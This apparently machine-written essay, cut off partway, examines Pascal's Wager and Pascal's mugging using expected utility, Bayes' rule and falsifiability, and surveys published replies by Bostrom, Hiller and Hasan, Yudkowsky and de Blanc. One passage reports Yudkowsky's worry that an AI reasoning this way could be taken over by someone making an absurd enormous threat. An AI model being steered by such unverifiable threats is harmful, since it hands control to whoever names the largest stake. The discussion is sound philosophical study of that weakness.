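# Threats of infinite punishment and Pascal's mugging: how much weight an untestable claim of eternal torture deserves

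## The argument from enormous stakes

An argument from enormous stakes is a case for making a small sacrifice because refusing might bring an immense loss. Philosophers discuss two main versions. Pascal's Wager, from the seventeenth century, concerns belief in God and the prospect of eternal happiness. Pascal's mugging, from 2007, concerns a stranger who backs a demand with a finite but astronomically large threat or promise that is almost certainly false. Both belong to decision theory, the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain. People also meet the argument outside philosophy, as a plain warning that those who refuse will suffer for ever.

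Call the person who has to decide the target, and whoever makes or passes on the threat the claimant. The stake is the size of the good or harm that, on the claimant's account, depends on the target's choice. The bare argument then runs:

1. Complying would cost the target little.
2. If the claim is true, refusing will bring a vast punishment.
3. The target cannot be certain that the claim is false.
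4. Even a tiny chance of a vast punishment outweighs a small cost.
5. So the target should comply.

The claimant needs almost no evidence for any of this, only a punishment that is large enough and that the target cannot rule out. A little arithmetic shows why that might be enough.

### Credence, expected utility and Bayes' rule

A credence is a person's degree of belief in a claim, expressed as a probability from 0 to 1. Someone who thinks a coin is fair has a credence of 0.5 that it will land heads. A utility is a number for how much a person values an outcome. The expected utility of an act is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Hájek and Jackson illustrate this with a coin bet in *Pascalian Expectations and Explorations*. Heads wins $10, tails loses $1, and the person cares only about the money. Taking the bet has an expected utility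 of (0.5 × 10) + (0.5 × −1) = 4.5, and declining has an expected utility of 0. On the standard theory, a rational person picks the act with the higher expected utility, so they take the bet.

The same sum works for threats. Suppose that complying costs 5 units of utility, and that the target has a credence of one in a million that refusing will bring a harm of 100 million units. Refusing then has an expected utility of −100, against −5 for complying. In general, if *c* is the cost, *p* the credence and *S* the stake, complying comes out ahead whenever *p* × *S* is greater than *c*. (This takes for granted that complying removes the danger and creates no new one, which opposite threats will put in doubt.)

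Rearranged, the condition is that *S* exceeds *c* ÷ *p*. As long as *p* is not zero, *c* ÷ *p* is finite, however small *p* is, and a claimant can always name a larger number without giving anything up. A target who would lose 5 units by paying, and whose credence is one in a trillion, holds out only until the stakes exceed 5 trillion units.

Credences ought to move with evidence, and Bayes' rule gives the amount. It is easiest to use with odds, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) defines as the probability of a claim divided by the probability that it is false; a horse whose odds of winning are 7 to 5 has a 7 in 12 chance. The probability a person gives a claim before taking the evidence into account is the prior. The likelihood ratio is how probable the evidence is if the claim is true, divided by how probable it is if the claim is false. Then:

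new odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

A medical example from Yudkowsky's *Introduction to Bayes' rule* (2016) illustrates the rule. In a group of patients, one is sick for every four who are healthy, so the prior odds of sickness are 1 to 4. A test comes back positive for 90% of the sick and 30% of the healthy, a likelihood ratio of 3. After a positive result, the odds of sickness are 3 to 4, a probability of about 43%. The patient is still more likely to be healthy, because sickness was less likely to begin with.

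The same reasoning applies when the evidence is a threat instead of a test. Suppose a stranger tells his target that he will torture her forever unless she pays. Before he spoke, she put the odds that he had such a power at 1 to a trillion, and she thinks he is ten times as likely to make the threat if he has the power as if he doesn't. Her odds rise to 10 to a trillion, or 1 to 100 billion. In everyday life she would treat odds that small as zero and ignore him. But an expected-utility calculation doesn't round small probabilities to zero, so if the threatened harm is large enough, the expected loss from refusing will exceed the payment even at these odds.

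### Pascal's Wager

Blaise Pascal (1623–1662), the French mathematician and religious writer, helped found probability theory. He left the Wager among his notes for a book he never finished. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager* quotes the historian of probability Ian Hacking, who described the manuscript as two pieces of paper with handwriting running in all directions. Hacking also called the Wager the first well-understood contribution to decision theory.

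In the *Pensées*, Pascal holds that reason cannot settle whether God exists, and compares the question to a coin spinning at the far end of an infinite distance. An imagined opponent replies that the right course is not to bet at all. Pascal answers, "you must wager. It is not optional." A person who puts off the question lives as an unbeliever in the meantime. Pascal therefore compares what each way of living might gain or lose, and sets a finite stake, the pleasures of a worldly life, against the chance of an infinitely happy one.

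Modern philosophers put the comparison in a table, where ∞ is the utility of salvation and *f*₁, *f*₂ and *f*₃ are any finite numbers.

| | God exists | God does not exist |
|---|---|---|
| Wager for God | ∞ | *f*₁ |
| Wager against God | *f*₂ | *f*₃ |

The argument has three premises:

1. The table gives the right utilities.
2. Rationality requires a credence above zero that God exists.
3. Rationality requires the act with the highest expected utility.

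If *p* is the credence that God exists, wagering for God has an expected utility of (*p* × ∞) + ((1 − *p*) × *f*₁), which is infinite for any ordinary *p* above zero. Wagering against God has an expected utility of (*p* × *f*₂) + ((1 − *p*) × *f*₃), which is finite. So one should wager for God whether *p* is a half or one in a billion. Pascal stresses the reward. The threat of hell is a variant, which some critics express by replacing *f*₂ with minus infinity.

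The second premise matters well beyond religion, since every argument of this kind needs a credence above zero. A strict atheist can stop the Wager by assigning zero, because zero times infinity, on the usual convention, is zero. But a credence of zero is hard to defend. By Bayes' rule, no finite likelihood ratio can raise prior odds of zero, so the atheist would have to say that no possible experience could count as evidence for God. Even if God's existence is either necessary or impossible, that doesn't justify a credence of zero. Hájek and Jackson compare Goldbach's conjecture, the unproved claim that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. It too is either necessarily true or necessarily false, yet nobody who lacks a proof should have a credence of 0 or 1 in it. The same humility seems to apply to a stranger's threat, however silly it sounds.

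Accepting Pascal's Wager involves a greater sacrifice than the word "wager" suggests. Pascal grants that nobody can believe at will, so he advises the unbeliever to act as believers do, taking holy water and having masses said, until belief follows. He is recommending a lifelong practice, which seems a small sacrifice only when compared with infinite stakes. In the later versions, a person has to give up only a small amount of money.

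### The two muggings

In 2007 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, posted a puzzle on the blog *Overcoming Bias*. Yudkowsky (2007), in *Pascal's Mugging*, imagines a stranger who demands five dollars and says that otherwise he will use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill 3^^^^3 people. The number is in Knuth's up-arrow notation, a shorthand for numbers too large to write in any usual way. Each extra arrow repeats the operation before it:

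- 3^3 is ordinary exponentiation, 3 × 3 × 3 = 27.
- 3^^3 is 3^(3^3), or 3^27, which is 7,625,597,484,987.
- 3^^^3 is 3^^(3^^3), a tower of threes, each one the exponent of the three below it, 7,625,597,484,987 levels high.

The number 3^^^3 already has far more digits than the known universe has atoms, and the stranger's threat involves 3^^^^3 victims. Yudkowsky was troubled that such a large number can be stated so briefly. His concern came from Solomonoff induction, a formal version of the rule that simpler explanations deserve more belief. Under Solomonoff induction, the prior probability of a hypothesis depends on the length of the shortest computer program that describes it, and each additional bit halves the probability. The story about powers from outside the Matrix needs a long program, so its prior is minute. But making the number of victims vastly larger adds hardly anything to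 the program's length. Yudkowsky suggests imagining a fraction written as a decimal point, then as many zeros as the Bible has characters, then a 1. Multiplying 3^^^^3 by that fraction leaves a number that is, for any practical purpose, still 3^^^^3.

Yudkowsky supposed that a human would laugh and keep the five dollars. He worried about an AI built to follow this reasoning, which would not have that reaction to stop it from paying. Unless the probabilities of all the extreme outcomes happened to cancel exactly, the tiny remaining difference would decide what the AI did, and a philosopher could take control of it with a joke. Yudkowsky said he would sooner doubt his own grasp of rationality than pay, but he had no satisfactory reason for this and left the problem to any philosophers reading.

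*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) replaces the threat with an offer. In this three-page dialogue, a mugger stops Pascal in a dark alley, finds that he has forgotten his gun, and proposes a deal instead. If Pascal hands over his wallet, the mugger will bring back ten times its contents tomorrow. Pascal puts the chance of that at perhaps 1 in 1,000 and declines. The mugger raises the offer to 2,000 times the contents, which would be a bargain at 1 in 1,000. Pascal reasonably declines again, because the wallet holds 10 livres and he doubts that the man even has 20,000, which makes the larger promise much less credible than the smaller.

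The mugger then changes the currency. He claims to be an Operator of the Seventh Dimension who can supply any finite amount of happiness he chooses. Pascal gives this a credence of one in a quadrillion (a quadrillion is 1 followed by 15 zeros). The mugger asks for a second figure, the probability that he has the powers and will also keep any promise he makes that night, however extravagant. Pascal says one in 10 quadrillion. The sums follow:

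- The wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal, or 1 unit.
- A promise of 10 quadrillion happy days would have an expected value of 1 unit, and the deal would be fair.
- The mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion days. Their expected value is 100 units, which leaves a surplus of 99, or "nearly 100", once Pascal has given up the wallet.

Pascal admits that he can find no flaw in the mathematics, and pays.

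The mugger's success depends on the order of his questions. When he offered money, Pascal's credence fell as the promised sum grew, so raising the offer didn't help the mugger. Then Pascal agreed to state a single credence that would apply to every promise the mugger might make, which let the mugger choose a promise large enough to outweigh Pascal's doubt. Whether Pascal should have agreed to this is one of the main disputes about the case. Hájek and Jackson add that if a mere possibility of vast reward is enough, Pascal need not wait for a mugger. Any passer-by who has said nothing might also have such powers, so he ought to offer his wallet to strangers. Most people take this as proof that something has gone wrong, but some philosophers defend the view called fanaticism because they think the alternatives are worse.

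### Infinite stakes, threats and other people

These cases involve different arguments, so a reply that works against one may not work against the rest. *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* (Balfour, 2021) helps to separate them with another dialogue. In a pub, a mugger warns a descendant of Pascal that a secret group is preparing a plague. The mugger says that the brewery whose beer the descendant is drinking also makes vaccines, and needs £2 more to keep its factory's electricity on. The descendant gives the plague a credence of one in a billion. If the plague is real, he thinks there is a one-in-a-million chance that buying a pint would save humanity, so he gives the whole story a credence of one in a quadrillion. If humanity survives, ten quadrillion people may yet live. Buying the mugger a pint therefore saves ten lives in expectation.

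| Case | Size of stake | What the claimant offers | Who bears the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pascal's Wager | Infinite | Promise of a reward from God | The target |
| The Wager with hell | Infinite | Threat of a punishment from God | The target |
| Yudkowsky's mugger | Finite | Threat to kill | Strangers |
| Bostrom's mugger | Finite | Promise to reward | The target |
| Balfour's mugger | Finite | Warning about a third party | Humanity |

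Some objections apply only if the stake is infinite. By the Wager's own arithmetic, tossing a coin to decide whether to believe has the same infinite expected utility as believing. Such objections are not enough to dismiss a threat of endless torture, because the claimant can threaten a trillion trillion years instead. In Bostrom's dialogue, Pascal confesses to doubts about infinity, and the mugger assures him that his powers are "strictly finite". The Wager can also do without infinity. Hájek and Jackson observe that its audience is finite, so somebody in it has the lowest credence above zero, and a sufficiently large finite reward will move even that person.

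Threats and promises differ in the motives of the people involved, but not in the calculation, where avoiding a loss of 100 units counts for as much as gaining 100. Yudkowsky's stranger would do the killing himself, and the threat is useful to him only if people pay. A preacher who warns of hell does not control it, and may sincerely believe that he is doing the listener a kindness. Balfour's mugger also claims only to report a danger, though he gets a drink by doing so. Pascal himself objected to threats in Section 3 of the *Pensées*, where he wrote that to put religion into people by force and threats is to put terror there and not religion. His objection is to the method, and does not show that a threat is false.

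The threats also differ in who would suffer. A target threatened with her own punishment may decide that the risk is hers to take, but she cannot say that as easily when the threat is to the people in Yudkowsky's simulation. Someone who cares only about his own fate can ignore those people, but the Wager still applies to him. Claimants may well use both appeals at once. Bostrom's mugger, after winning the argument by appealing to Pascal's own happiness, adds that a crowd of orphans in the Seventh Dimension will benefit from the foreign exchange.

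A target who wants neither to obey such a claim nor merely to laugh at it has these questions to answer, in this order:

1. What could she observe that would be more probable if the claim were true than if it were false?
2. How probable is the claim, and how far should that probability fall as the claimant raises the stake?
3. Which opposite claims, with punishments for complying, deserve a place beside it?
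4. How bad can the punishment count as being, and is there a limit?
5. Should she maximize expected utility when the probabilities are this small, or may she ignore them?
6. Who gains if she pays, and what follows from being known as someone who does?
7. Would any of her answers change if the power behind the threat were an advanced AI and not a god?

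## What evidence could bear on the threat

Suppose a stranger demands money from a woman and threatens to torture her that night if she refuses. If she keeps the money and the night passes quietly, she has good evidence that he was bluffing. But if he had threatened to torture her after her death, neither that night nor any later one in her life would give her evidence either way, because she would expect them to pass quietly whether or not he had the power. Claimants sometimes present this as a strength of the threat, since nobody can prove it false.

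People call threats untestable for different reasons. Sometimes a claim is only hard to check in the time available. An investigator could look into the plague that Balfour's mugger describes and ask the brewery about its electricity, but the man in the pub has to decide on the spot. If Pascal hands over his wallet, he can find out tomorrow whether Bostrom's mugger brings back ten times its contents. No living person can check a threat of torture after death, although the person threatened may find out eventually. In Yudkowsky's version, the person threatened might never find out. The victims live in a simulation, and unless the stranger chooses to show them to her, she would observe the same things whether they died, lived or had never existed. She would be equally unable to learn of torture in a region of space so distant that no signal from it can reach us.

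### Falsifiability

A claim is falsifiable if some possible observation would count against it. The philosopher Karl Popper, who made the idea famous, traces it in *Conjectures and Refutations* (1962) to Vienna in 1919, where admirers of the psychologists Sigmund Freud and Alfred Adler were impressed that the two men's theories could explain anything a person did. Popper imagined one man who pushes a child into the water to drown it, and another who gives his life trying to save the child. An Adlerian could attribute both acts to feelings of inferiority, saying that the first man needed to prove he dared to commit a crime and the second that he dared to attempt a rescue. Einstein's theory of gravitation, by contrast, implied that stars close to the sun would appear slightly out of place, and photographs of an eclipse could have shown that they did not. Popper concluded that an observation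 supports a theory only if it could have contradicted it. He called it a soothsayer's trick to make predictions so vague that they can hardly fail.

Popper used falsifiability to separate science from everything else, and he thought an unfalsifiable claim could still be meaningful, important and even true. But being irrefutable is no reason to believe a claim. Determinism, the view that the present state of the world fixes its whole future, and its denial are both irrefutable, as Popper points out, but they cannot both be true.

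Some of Popper's examples resemble supernatural threats. One is the claim that there is a Latin formula which cures all diseases when pronounced with the proper ritual. Nobody could try every formula in every manner, so no run of failures refutes it. Popper still thinks it reasonable to believe the claim false, because "everything we know about diseases tells against its being true." Another example is the claim that there is a series of Latin couplets which makes the Devil appear if someone recites it at the right time and place. Popper adds that in an infinite universe, the bare claim that such a recital exists somewhere is almost certain to be true on the ordinary theory of probability, and no observation can lower that probability.

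The claimant's threat is that this particular target will be tortured if she refuses to pay. The size of the universe doesn't make that more likely, even though in an infinite universe it may well be probable that some being somewhere tortures people for refusing money to strangers.

### The gardener, the lunatic and the partisan

Antony Flew, a British philosopher, went further than Popper and argued that some religious claims end up with no content. His 1950 paper *Theology & Falsification* describes two explorers who find a clearing full of flowers and weeds. One says that a gardener must tend it. They keep watch, put up an electrified fence and patrol with bloodhounds, but never find anyone. After each failure the believer adds a qualification, until his gardener is invisible, intangible, silent and without scent. The sceptic asks how such a gardener differs from no gardener at all. Flew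 called this process "death by a thousand qualifications", because he thought a statement asserts something only if it rules something out.

The target understands what it would be like for the threat of torture to come true, so it is hard to accept that the threat could be neither true nor false. If it were neither, she would not need to look for evidence about it.

Suppose the sceptic in the parable starts with even odds that there is a gardener, and thinks that nine out of ten possible gardeners would have set off the fence or the dogs. The vigil rules those out, so the odds fall to 1 to 10, a probability of about 9%. Further watching won't lower the odds, because only undetectable gardeners remain. But the believer can't restore the original odds by explaining that he meant an undetectable gardener all along. Similarly, a claimant who threatens lightning by midnight, and says after none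 strikes that the punishment comes after death, has lost credibility even though his new threat can't be tested.

*Theology & Falsification* (Flew, Hare and Mitchell, 1971) sets out Flew's exchange with two philosophers who replied to him. R. M. Hare described a lunatic who is convinced that all dons (university teachers) want to murder him. His friends introduce him to one kindly don after another, but he attributes the kindness to cunning each time. The lunatic asserts nothing by Flew's test, yet he is plainly wrong about dons. Hare called this kind of basic outlook a blik and held that sane people have bliks too. For example, a driver trusts the steel in his steering, though no finite number of safe journeys could prove that it will hold.

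The lunatic thinks that a murderous don would be just as friendly as a harmless one. Given that belief, he is right not to change his mind when he meets a friendly don, so his mistake must be in his starting credences. Someone who cannot shake off an untestable threat may be in the same position. Looking for more evidence will not help her, so she has to ask why the threat seemed plausible in the first place.

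Basil Mitchell, the other respondent, thought Flew had misdescribed believers. In his story, a member of a wartime resistance spends a night talking with a stranger, who says he commands the resistance and asks the partisan to trust him whatever happens. Afterwards the partisan sometimes sees the stranger helping his friends, and sometimes sees him in police uniform, handing patriots over to the enemy. The partisan admits the uniform counts against his belief, but he does not let it count decisively because the stranger impressed him so deeply that night.

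Mitchell says that nobody can tell in advance how long such trust stays reasonable. By Bayes' rule, that depends on the starting odds and the strength of the later evidence. If the night's conversation left the partisan with odds of 1,000 to 1 in the Stranger's favour, and each arrest is three times as likely if the Stranger is a traitor, seven arrests will bring the odds below even, provided that he sees no further evidence in the Stranger's favour. He can hold out that long because he began with good evidence about the Stranger. Pascal has no such evidence about his mugger, whom he has just met in an alley.

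### Finding out after death

John Hick, a British philosopher of religion, gave a different answer to the charge that religious claims lack content. He argued that people might check them after they die. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Hick (1922—2012)* recounts his parable of two men on the same road, one who believes that it leads to a Celestial City and one who believes that it leads nowhere. Nothing along the way settles the matter, but they will find out who was right when they turn the last corner. Hick called this eschatological verification, after the branch of theology that deals with the last things. Such a check could confirm the afterlife that Christians expect but could not refute it, because if death is the end, nobody will be there to learn that they were wrong.

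A threat of hell works in the same way. Hick's argument shows that the threat is a genuine claim, but it gives the target no evidence about whether the threat is true while she is alive. Nielsen's 1963 critical discussion, *Eschatological Verification*, reports Hick's view that nobody can appeal to the expected afterlife as evidence for theism now. Hick's *Eschatological Verification Reconsidered* calls the present world "religiously ambiguous", meaning that people can experience it either religiously or non-religiously.

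Kavka (1976), in *Eschatological Falsification*, argues that on Hick's assumptions, experiences after death could refute belief in the Christian God as well as confirm it. Kavka notes that Hick once allowed for this in a passage about a "satanic vision" of an all-powerful and wholly evil being, but left the passage out of the second edition of his book. Similarly, someone who pays a claimant to escape torture might discover after death that a higher power punishes people for paying.

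Even if the torture came, it would not confirm the whole threat. Hick accepted that survival after death might turn out to be just a surprising natural fact, with no God behind it. Similarly, pain after death would not by itself show that the target was suffering *because* she had refused. She also could never confirm that the torture was endless, and the infinite version of the argument gets all its force from that claim. If the torture stopped, she would know the claim was false, but after a million years of it she would have the same evidence as if it were going to stop the next day.

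### What untestability proves

When an observation is equally probable whether a claim is true or false, the likelihood ratio is 1, so Bayes' rule leaves the prior odds unchanged. A target who gave the threat a credence of one in a trillion before such an observation still gives it one in a trillion afterwards, and a neighbour who began at one half stays at one half. If every observation is like this, evidence can't help a claimant build a case for the threat, but it also can't lower anyone's credence below their prior.

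Untestability does not make the prior low. If someone tosses a fair coin into a volcano without looking, nobody will ever find out how it landed, but the right credence in heads is still a half. A target of the threat who says "nobody could test that, so it deserves no weight" needs further argument to reach that conclusion.

The target needs a reason to think the threat was improbable to begin with. Background knowledge may provide one, as it does with Popper's Latin cure, and so may the amount of detail in the threat. For the story to be true, there must be life after death, some being must control it, that being must care about this particular payment, it must punish refusal forever, and the claimant must have found all this out. If the target gives each of these five conditions a one-in-ten chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, her probability for the whole story is 1 in 100,000. Someone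 who already believes in a God who judges the dead will give some of these conditions a much higher probability, and she has no reason to change her mind just because the threat is untestable.

She also needs a reason to give an improbable threat little weight. The expected-utility sum doesn't provide one, because a large enough stake makes up for any credence above zero. She must assume that her credence falls as the stake grows, that opposite threats cancel this one, that there is a limit to how bad any punishment can count as being, or that she may ignore small probabilities.

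Few threats are untestable in the strict sense. A failed search can be evidence against a claim without refuting it. Popper says that learned men searched for the philosopher's stone for almost 2,000 years and that their failure to find it proves nothing. But if they had, say, a one-in-ten chance of finding the stone if it existed, their failure had a probability of 0.9 if it existed and 1 if it did not. This likelihood ratio of 0.9 should have lowered their credence in the stone's existence a little.

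The target can do better than the alchemists by asking for a demonstration. A being that can torture people for ever could presumably make an object float. If a fraud would always refuse and a real being would refuse half the time, a refusal halves the odds that the threat is real. The claimant may answer that the being forbids tests. This answer has a respectable precedent, since Mitchell's partisan refuses to test the Stranger and Mitchell quotes the biblical command not to tempt God. If such a being would certainly refuse, a refusal gives the target no evidence either way. But a being that forbids tests is a more specific kind of being, and so was less probable from the start.

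### The claimant's word as evidence

The target always observes that somebody has made the threat, and this can count as evidence even when they can't observe anything the threat describes.

The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume wrote the classic discussion of how much to trust such reports in his essay on miracles. Hume held that testimony can establish a miracle only if it would be even more miraculous for the testimony to be false than for the event to have happened. Testimony makes a claim more likely than not only when the likelihood ratio is greater than the odds against the claim. If those odds are 10 quadrillion to 1, the target needs a witness who is more than 10 quadrillion times as likely to say this if it is true as if it is false. A man in an alley does not meet that standard, because people lie, joke and suffer delusions far too often.

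Hume's rule about testimony gives Pascal an excellent reason not to believe the mugger, but it still leaves him with a credence above zero, which is all the mugger asked for.

Hiller and Hasan (2023), in *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, argue that the mugger's claim to have magic powers should not raise our credence that he has them. One might think it should do so at least slightly, since a stranger who says he has magic powers seems a better candidate than one who has said nothing. Their paper continues Bostrom's dialogue with a Mysterious Stranger, who remarks that someone with such enormous powers would hardly need to bother with Pascal's wallet. A man without them might need it badly. A note uses Bayes' rule to argue that a being with superpowers is much less likely to attempt a mugging than a person without them, so the demand is evidence that the mugger has no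 such powers.

Hiller and Hasan do not put a figure on "much less likely". Suppose that it is ten times less likely: one stranger in a million would make this demand if he had no powers, and one in 10 million if he had them. Take Pascal's one in 10 quadrillion, or 10⁻¹⁶, as the prior. (He names this figure after the mugger has asked for the wallet, so he may already have allowed for the demand, but it will do for an example.) The new credence is

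(10⁻⁷ × 10⁻¹⁶) ÷ [(10⁻⁷ × 10⁻¹⁶) + (10⁻⁶ × (1 − 10⁻¹⁶))] ≈ 10⁻¹⁷

Pascal's new credence, 10⁻¹⁷, is a tenth of the old one, but handing over the wallet still has the higher expected value. The mugger promised 1,000 quadrillion (10¹⁸) happy days, which were worth 100 units at the old credence and are worth 10 at the new one, while the wallet is worth 1. He can restore his old margin by promising 10¹⁹ days, since 10⁻¹⁷ × 10¹⁹ = 100. If the demand had been a thousand times likelier from a fraud than from an honest mugger, he would have needed a promise a thousand times larger. The demand therefore protects Pascal only if something else stops the mugger from raising the offer, or cancels it. Hiller and Hasan rely mainly on cancelling, since they think Pascal is just as likely to receive the bliss if he keeps his wallet.

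The mugger's words also may not count against him overall. If one ordinary stranger in a million would claim to be an Operator of the Seventh Dimension, and one real Operator in a hundred would, the claim by itself favours his having the powers by 10,000 to 1. But he also asks for money. If nearly every fraud who tells this story does that, and only one Operator in 100,000 does, the request counts against the powers by 100,000 to 1. Together, the claim and the request then count against the powers by ten to one, as the example assumed. If instead one Operator in 1,000 asks for money, they favour the powers by ten to one. Hiller and Hasan may well be right that an Operator would be very unlikely to want a wallet, but their conclusion depends on *how* unlikely, and nobody has any experience of Operators from which to estimate that.

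The mugger can offer a reason for wanting the money, such as the orphans who need foreign exchange or a wish to test Pascal's generosity. This supports his claim less than he might hope, because the chance that an Operator would ask for money already included the chance that it would have some such reason, and a fraud could make one up just as easily.

### Warnings from people who want nothing

Many people who warn of hell are not trying to get money. A preacher might take no payment, give up a comfortable life to spread his warning, and plainly believe every word. The argument from the demand does not apply to him, because he has not asked for anything that a fraud would be more likely to ask for. It is therefore a mistake to dismiss all such threats as extortion.

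A false warning can be sincere, so the target has to ask how likely the preacher would be to give the same warning if there were no hell. If he learned the doctrine from his parents, and they learned it from theirs, he would probably say exactly the same thing, and the likelihood ratio is close to 1. When a man warns that a bridge has collapsed, his sincerity matters a great deal, because he has probably seen the gap or spoken to somebody who has, and he would not believe it if the bridge were standing. The preacher's sincerity would carry the same weight only if his belief depended in some similar way on whether hell exists.

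Many believers trace their tradition to people they believe received a revelation. The evidence for the threat then depends on those first witnesses, and a million later believers who rely on the same few texts add very little to it. Honest mistakes about revelation must also be fairly common, since sincere people in different religions have reported revelations that contradict one another. Judging how reliable the first witnesses were requires examining the evidence for each religion, and a preacher's good character cannot settle the question.

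The person making the threat may not need his warning to make hell more probable. If the target had never thought about hell, the warning can bring it into her calculation for the first time without changing its probability. If the punishment is endless and her credence is above zero, he doesn't have to add anything for the Wager to apply.

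## How fast the probability should fall as the threat grows

If a target's credence in a threat stays fixed, the claimant can make up for her doubt, however strong, by naming a larger punishment. If her credence falls each time he raises the stake, he may gain nothing. Suppose he threatens a punishment a thousand times longer than before. If her credence drops to a tenth of what it was, her expected loss from refusing is a hundred times greater. If it drops to a thousandth, the expected loss is unchanged, and if it drops further, the expected loss shrinks. She is safe from escalation only if her credence starts low enough and falls at least in proportion to the stake, and she needs some reason for it to fall that fast.

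### Big promises from strangers

While Bostrom's mugger was still offering money, Pascal trusted the larger promise less. *Counting on numbers* (Baumann, 2009) notes that the mugger doesn't object to this. According to Gwern Branwen's *Notes on Pascal's Mugging*, Baumann objects to the single probability that Pascal states later, finding it "extremely implausible" that it doesn't depend on the promise.

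Baumann is plainly right about money, since even a man who has 20,000 livres will be less willing to part with them than with 100. It is less clear that the same holds for happiness from the Seventh Dimension, because an Operator who can create any finite amount may find a large gift no harder to give than a small one. Pascal's credence in a promise has to cover both limited and unlimited Operators. As the promise grows, fewer of the limited Operators could keep it, so the part of his credence that rests on them shrinks, but the part that rests on unlimited Operators stays the same. If he thinks there is one chance in 10²⁰ that the Operator is unlimited and will keep his word, his credence will never fall below that figure, and a promise of 10²² happy days is worth at least 100 days to him.

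The number might be evidence of fraud, since a liar loses nothing by exaggerating. But it could bring Pascal's credence down to anywhere near 1 in 3^^^^3 only if a fraud were about 3^^^^3 times as likely as a real Operator to name that number. Anyone who wants to name a gigantic number, honest or not, has only a few convenient choices, so the true ratio is surely much smaller.

### The mugger's Boss

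In their continuation of the dialogue, Hiller and Hasan have Pascal refuse to name a single probability. He points out that the mugger speaks second, so he can beat any figure by choosing a large enough promise. The mugger then asks for a rule that gives a probability for each promise. Pascal suggests that the chance of receiving *x* promised days of bliss is

1 ÷ (10⁶ × (*x* + 1,000))

For one day, that is about one in a billion. The expected gain from a promise of *x* days is *x* times this probability, or *x* ÷ (*x* + 1,000) millionths of a day. Since *x* is always less than *x* + 1,000, the gain never reaches a millionth of a day. A promise of 1,000 days is worth half a millionth of a day, and a promise of 1,000 quadrillion days is worth just under a millionth. In Bostrom's version, Pascal's wallet is worth a whole day, which is more than the expected gain from any of these promises.

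But Pascal hasn't heard the promise yet, so the mugger gets him to guess how likely each possible offer is. Pascal says that the chance of an offer of *x* days is 1 in 2ˣ, and the whole deal then comes to a few billionths of a day at most. The mugger's Boss then arrives. She has arranged that whenever the mugger offers *x* days, 2ˣ of his colleagues will silently promise Pascal *x* days each. The 2ˣ colleagues cancel the 1-in-2ˣ chance of the offer, so Pascal has to add up *x* ÷ (*x* + 1,000) millionths of a day for every possible *x*. These terms climb towards a millionth of a day, so the first million or so add up to a full day, and the total eventually passes any finite number. Pascal protests that the colleagues have only one chance in 1,000 quadrillion of being real, but an infinite total divided by 1,000 quadrillion is still infinite.

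The Boss succeeds because Pascal's rule accounts for only the *x* days in each promise, while the reward is *x* × 2ˣ days. If he had applied the rule to the whole reward, the expected gain would have stayed below a millionth of a day. Hiller and Hasan's Pascal makes a similar repair by replacing *x* with 2ˣ in his rule, which makes the total tiny again. The mugger answers that Pascal was content with the first rule until he saw what it implied, and that the Boss may have other powers he hasn't heard about. Pascal admits that he doesn't know what the rule should be, only that he wants one that lets him keep his wallet.

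Pascal also recognises the trick from a casino, where he paid a million rubles to play the St Petersburg game and left with four. In this game, somebody tosses a coin until it lands tails and pays the player 2ⁿ rubles, where *n* is the number of heads before that. The chance of exactly *n* heads is 1 in 2ⁿ⁺¹, so each possible value of *n* adds half a ruble to the expected winnings, which are therefore infinite.

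Hiller and Hasan quote the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's answer to the St Petersburg game, that anyone who offers it is a liar because nobody has an unlimited bank. If the casino can pay at most 2⁴⁰ rubles, about 1.1 trillion, the game is worth only 21 rubles. The same answer doesn't work against the mugger, because Pascal already thinks the mugger is almost certainly lying, and the infinite total comes from the remaining chance that he is telling the truth. The mugger doesn't even need a coin, since anybody can imagine that the next person they meet will secretly make the same offer.

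### Why simplicity doesn't help

An extravagant story might be improbable simply because it is complicated. Solomonoff induction penalizes a story for its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that describes it. *Pascal's Muggle* (Yudkowsky, 2013) shows how large this penalty can be. A story that needs 20 bits starts with odds of about a million to one against it. If the mugger offers to save a googol lives (10¹⁰⁰), a story of 332 bits is improbable enough to cancel the offer, because 2⁻³³² is about 10⁻¹⁰⁰. A full description of a being who runs our universe as a simulation, with its laws and his motives, could easily be longer than that. Canceling Bostrom's offer of 1,000 quadrillion days would take only 60 bits.

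The defence fails when the mugger offers to save a googolplex lives (a googolplex is 1 followed by a googol zeros). For the defence to work, the story would have to be more than a googol bits long, which is far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe (about 10⁸⁰). The story is much simpler than that, because a short program can produce a googolplex, and another can produce 3^^^^3.

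A person's credences in "exactly one victim", "exactly two victims" and so on cannot add up to more than 1, so they can't stay above 1 ÷ *N* for every large number *N*. They can still do so for some large numbers. A simplicity prior makes nearly all large numbers very improbable, because they have no short description, but it gives higher probabilities to the few with short names, which are the ones that a mugger will use.

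In *Pascal's Mugging*, Yudkowsky also considered penalising hypotheses for the computing power they require. This would solve the problem of 3^^^^3 simulated people, but it would also favour the hypothesis that the galaxies are lights on a painted backdrop, which takes far less computing than real galaxies do, so he doubted that the penalty was correct. Branwen defends judging hypotheses by their simplicity, pointing out that 3^^^^3 is short only in our notation. Other languages would need a gigantic program for it, and he suggests that the average program length over all languages is about 3^^^^3. But a program in one general-purpose language can run in another with a translator, whose length doesn't depend on the number. The languages in which 3^^^^3 takes 3^^^^3 bits need translators of about that length, and it is hard to see why they should count equally in the average.

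### De Blanc's theorem

The trouble doesn't depend on anybody making a threat. Peter de Blanc, a mathematician, proved a general result about it in 2007. De Blanc (2007), in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, imagines an agent who feeds whole numbers into an unknown environment and gets whole numbers back. She has tried a finite number of inputs so far. He makes three assumptions:

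- Her hypotheses include every computable rule that fits the results she has seen.
- Each of these rules has a probability above zero, and the probabilities don't shrink too fast. If someone numbers all the programs, there is a computable function that takes a program's number and gives a positive lower limit for its probability.
- Her utilities are unbounded, and their size is at least that of some unbounded computable function.

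It follows that the expected utility of every input she has not yet tried is undefined.

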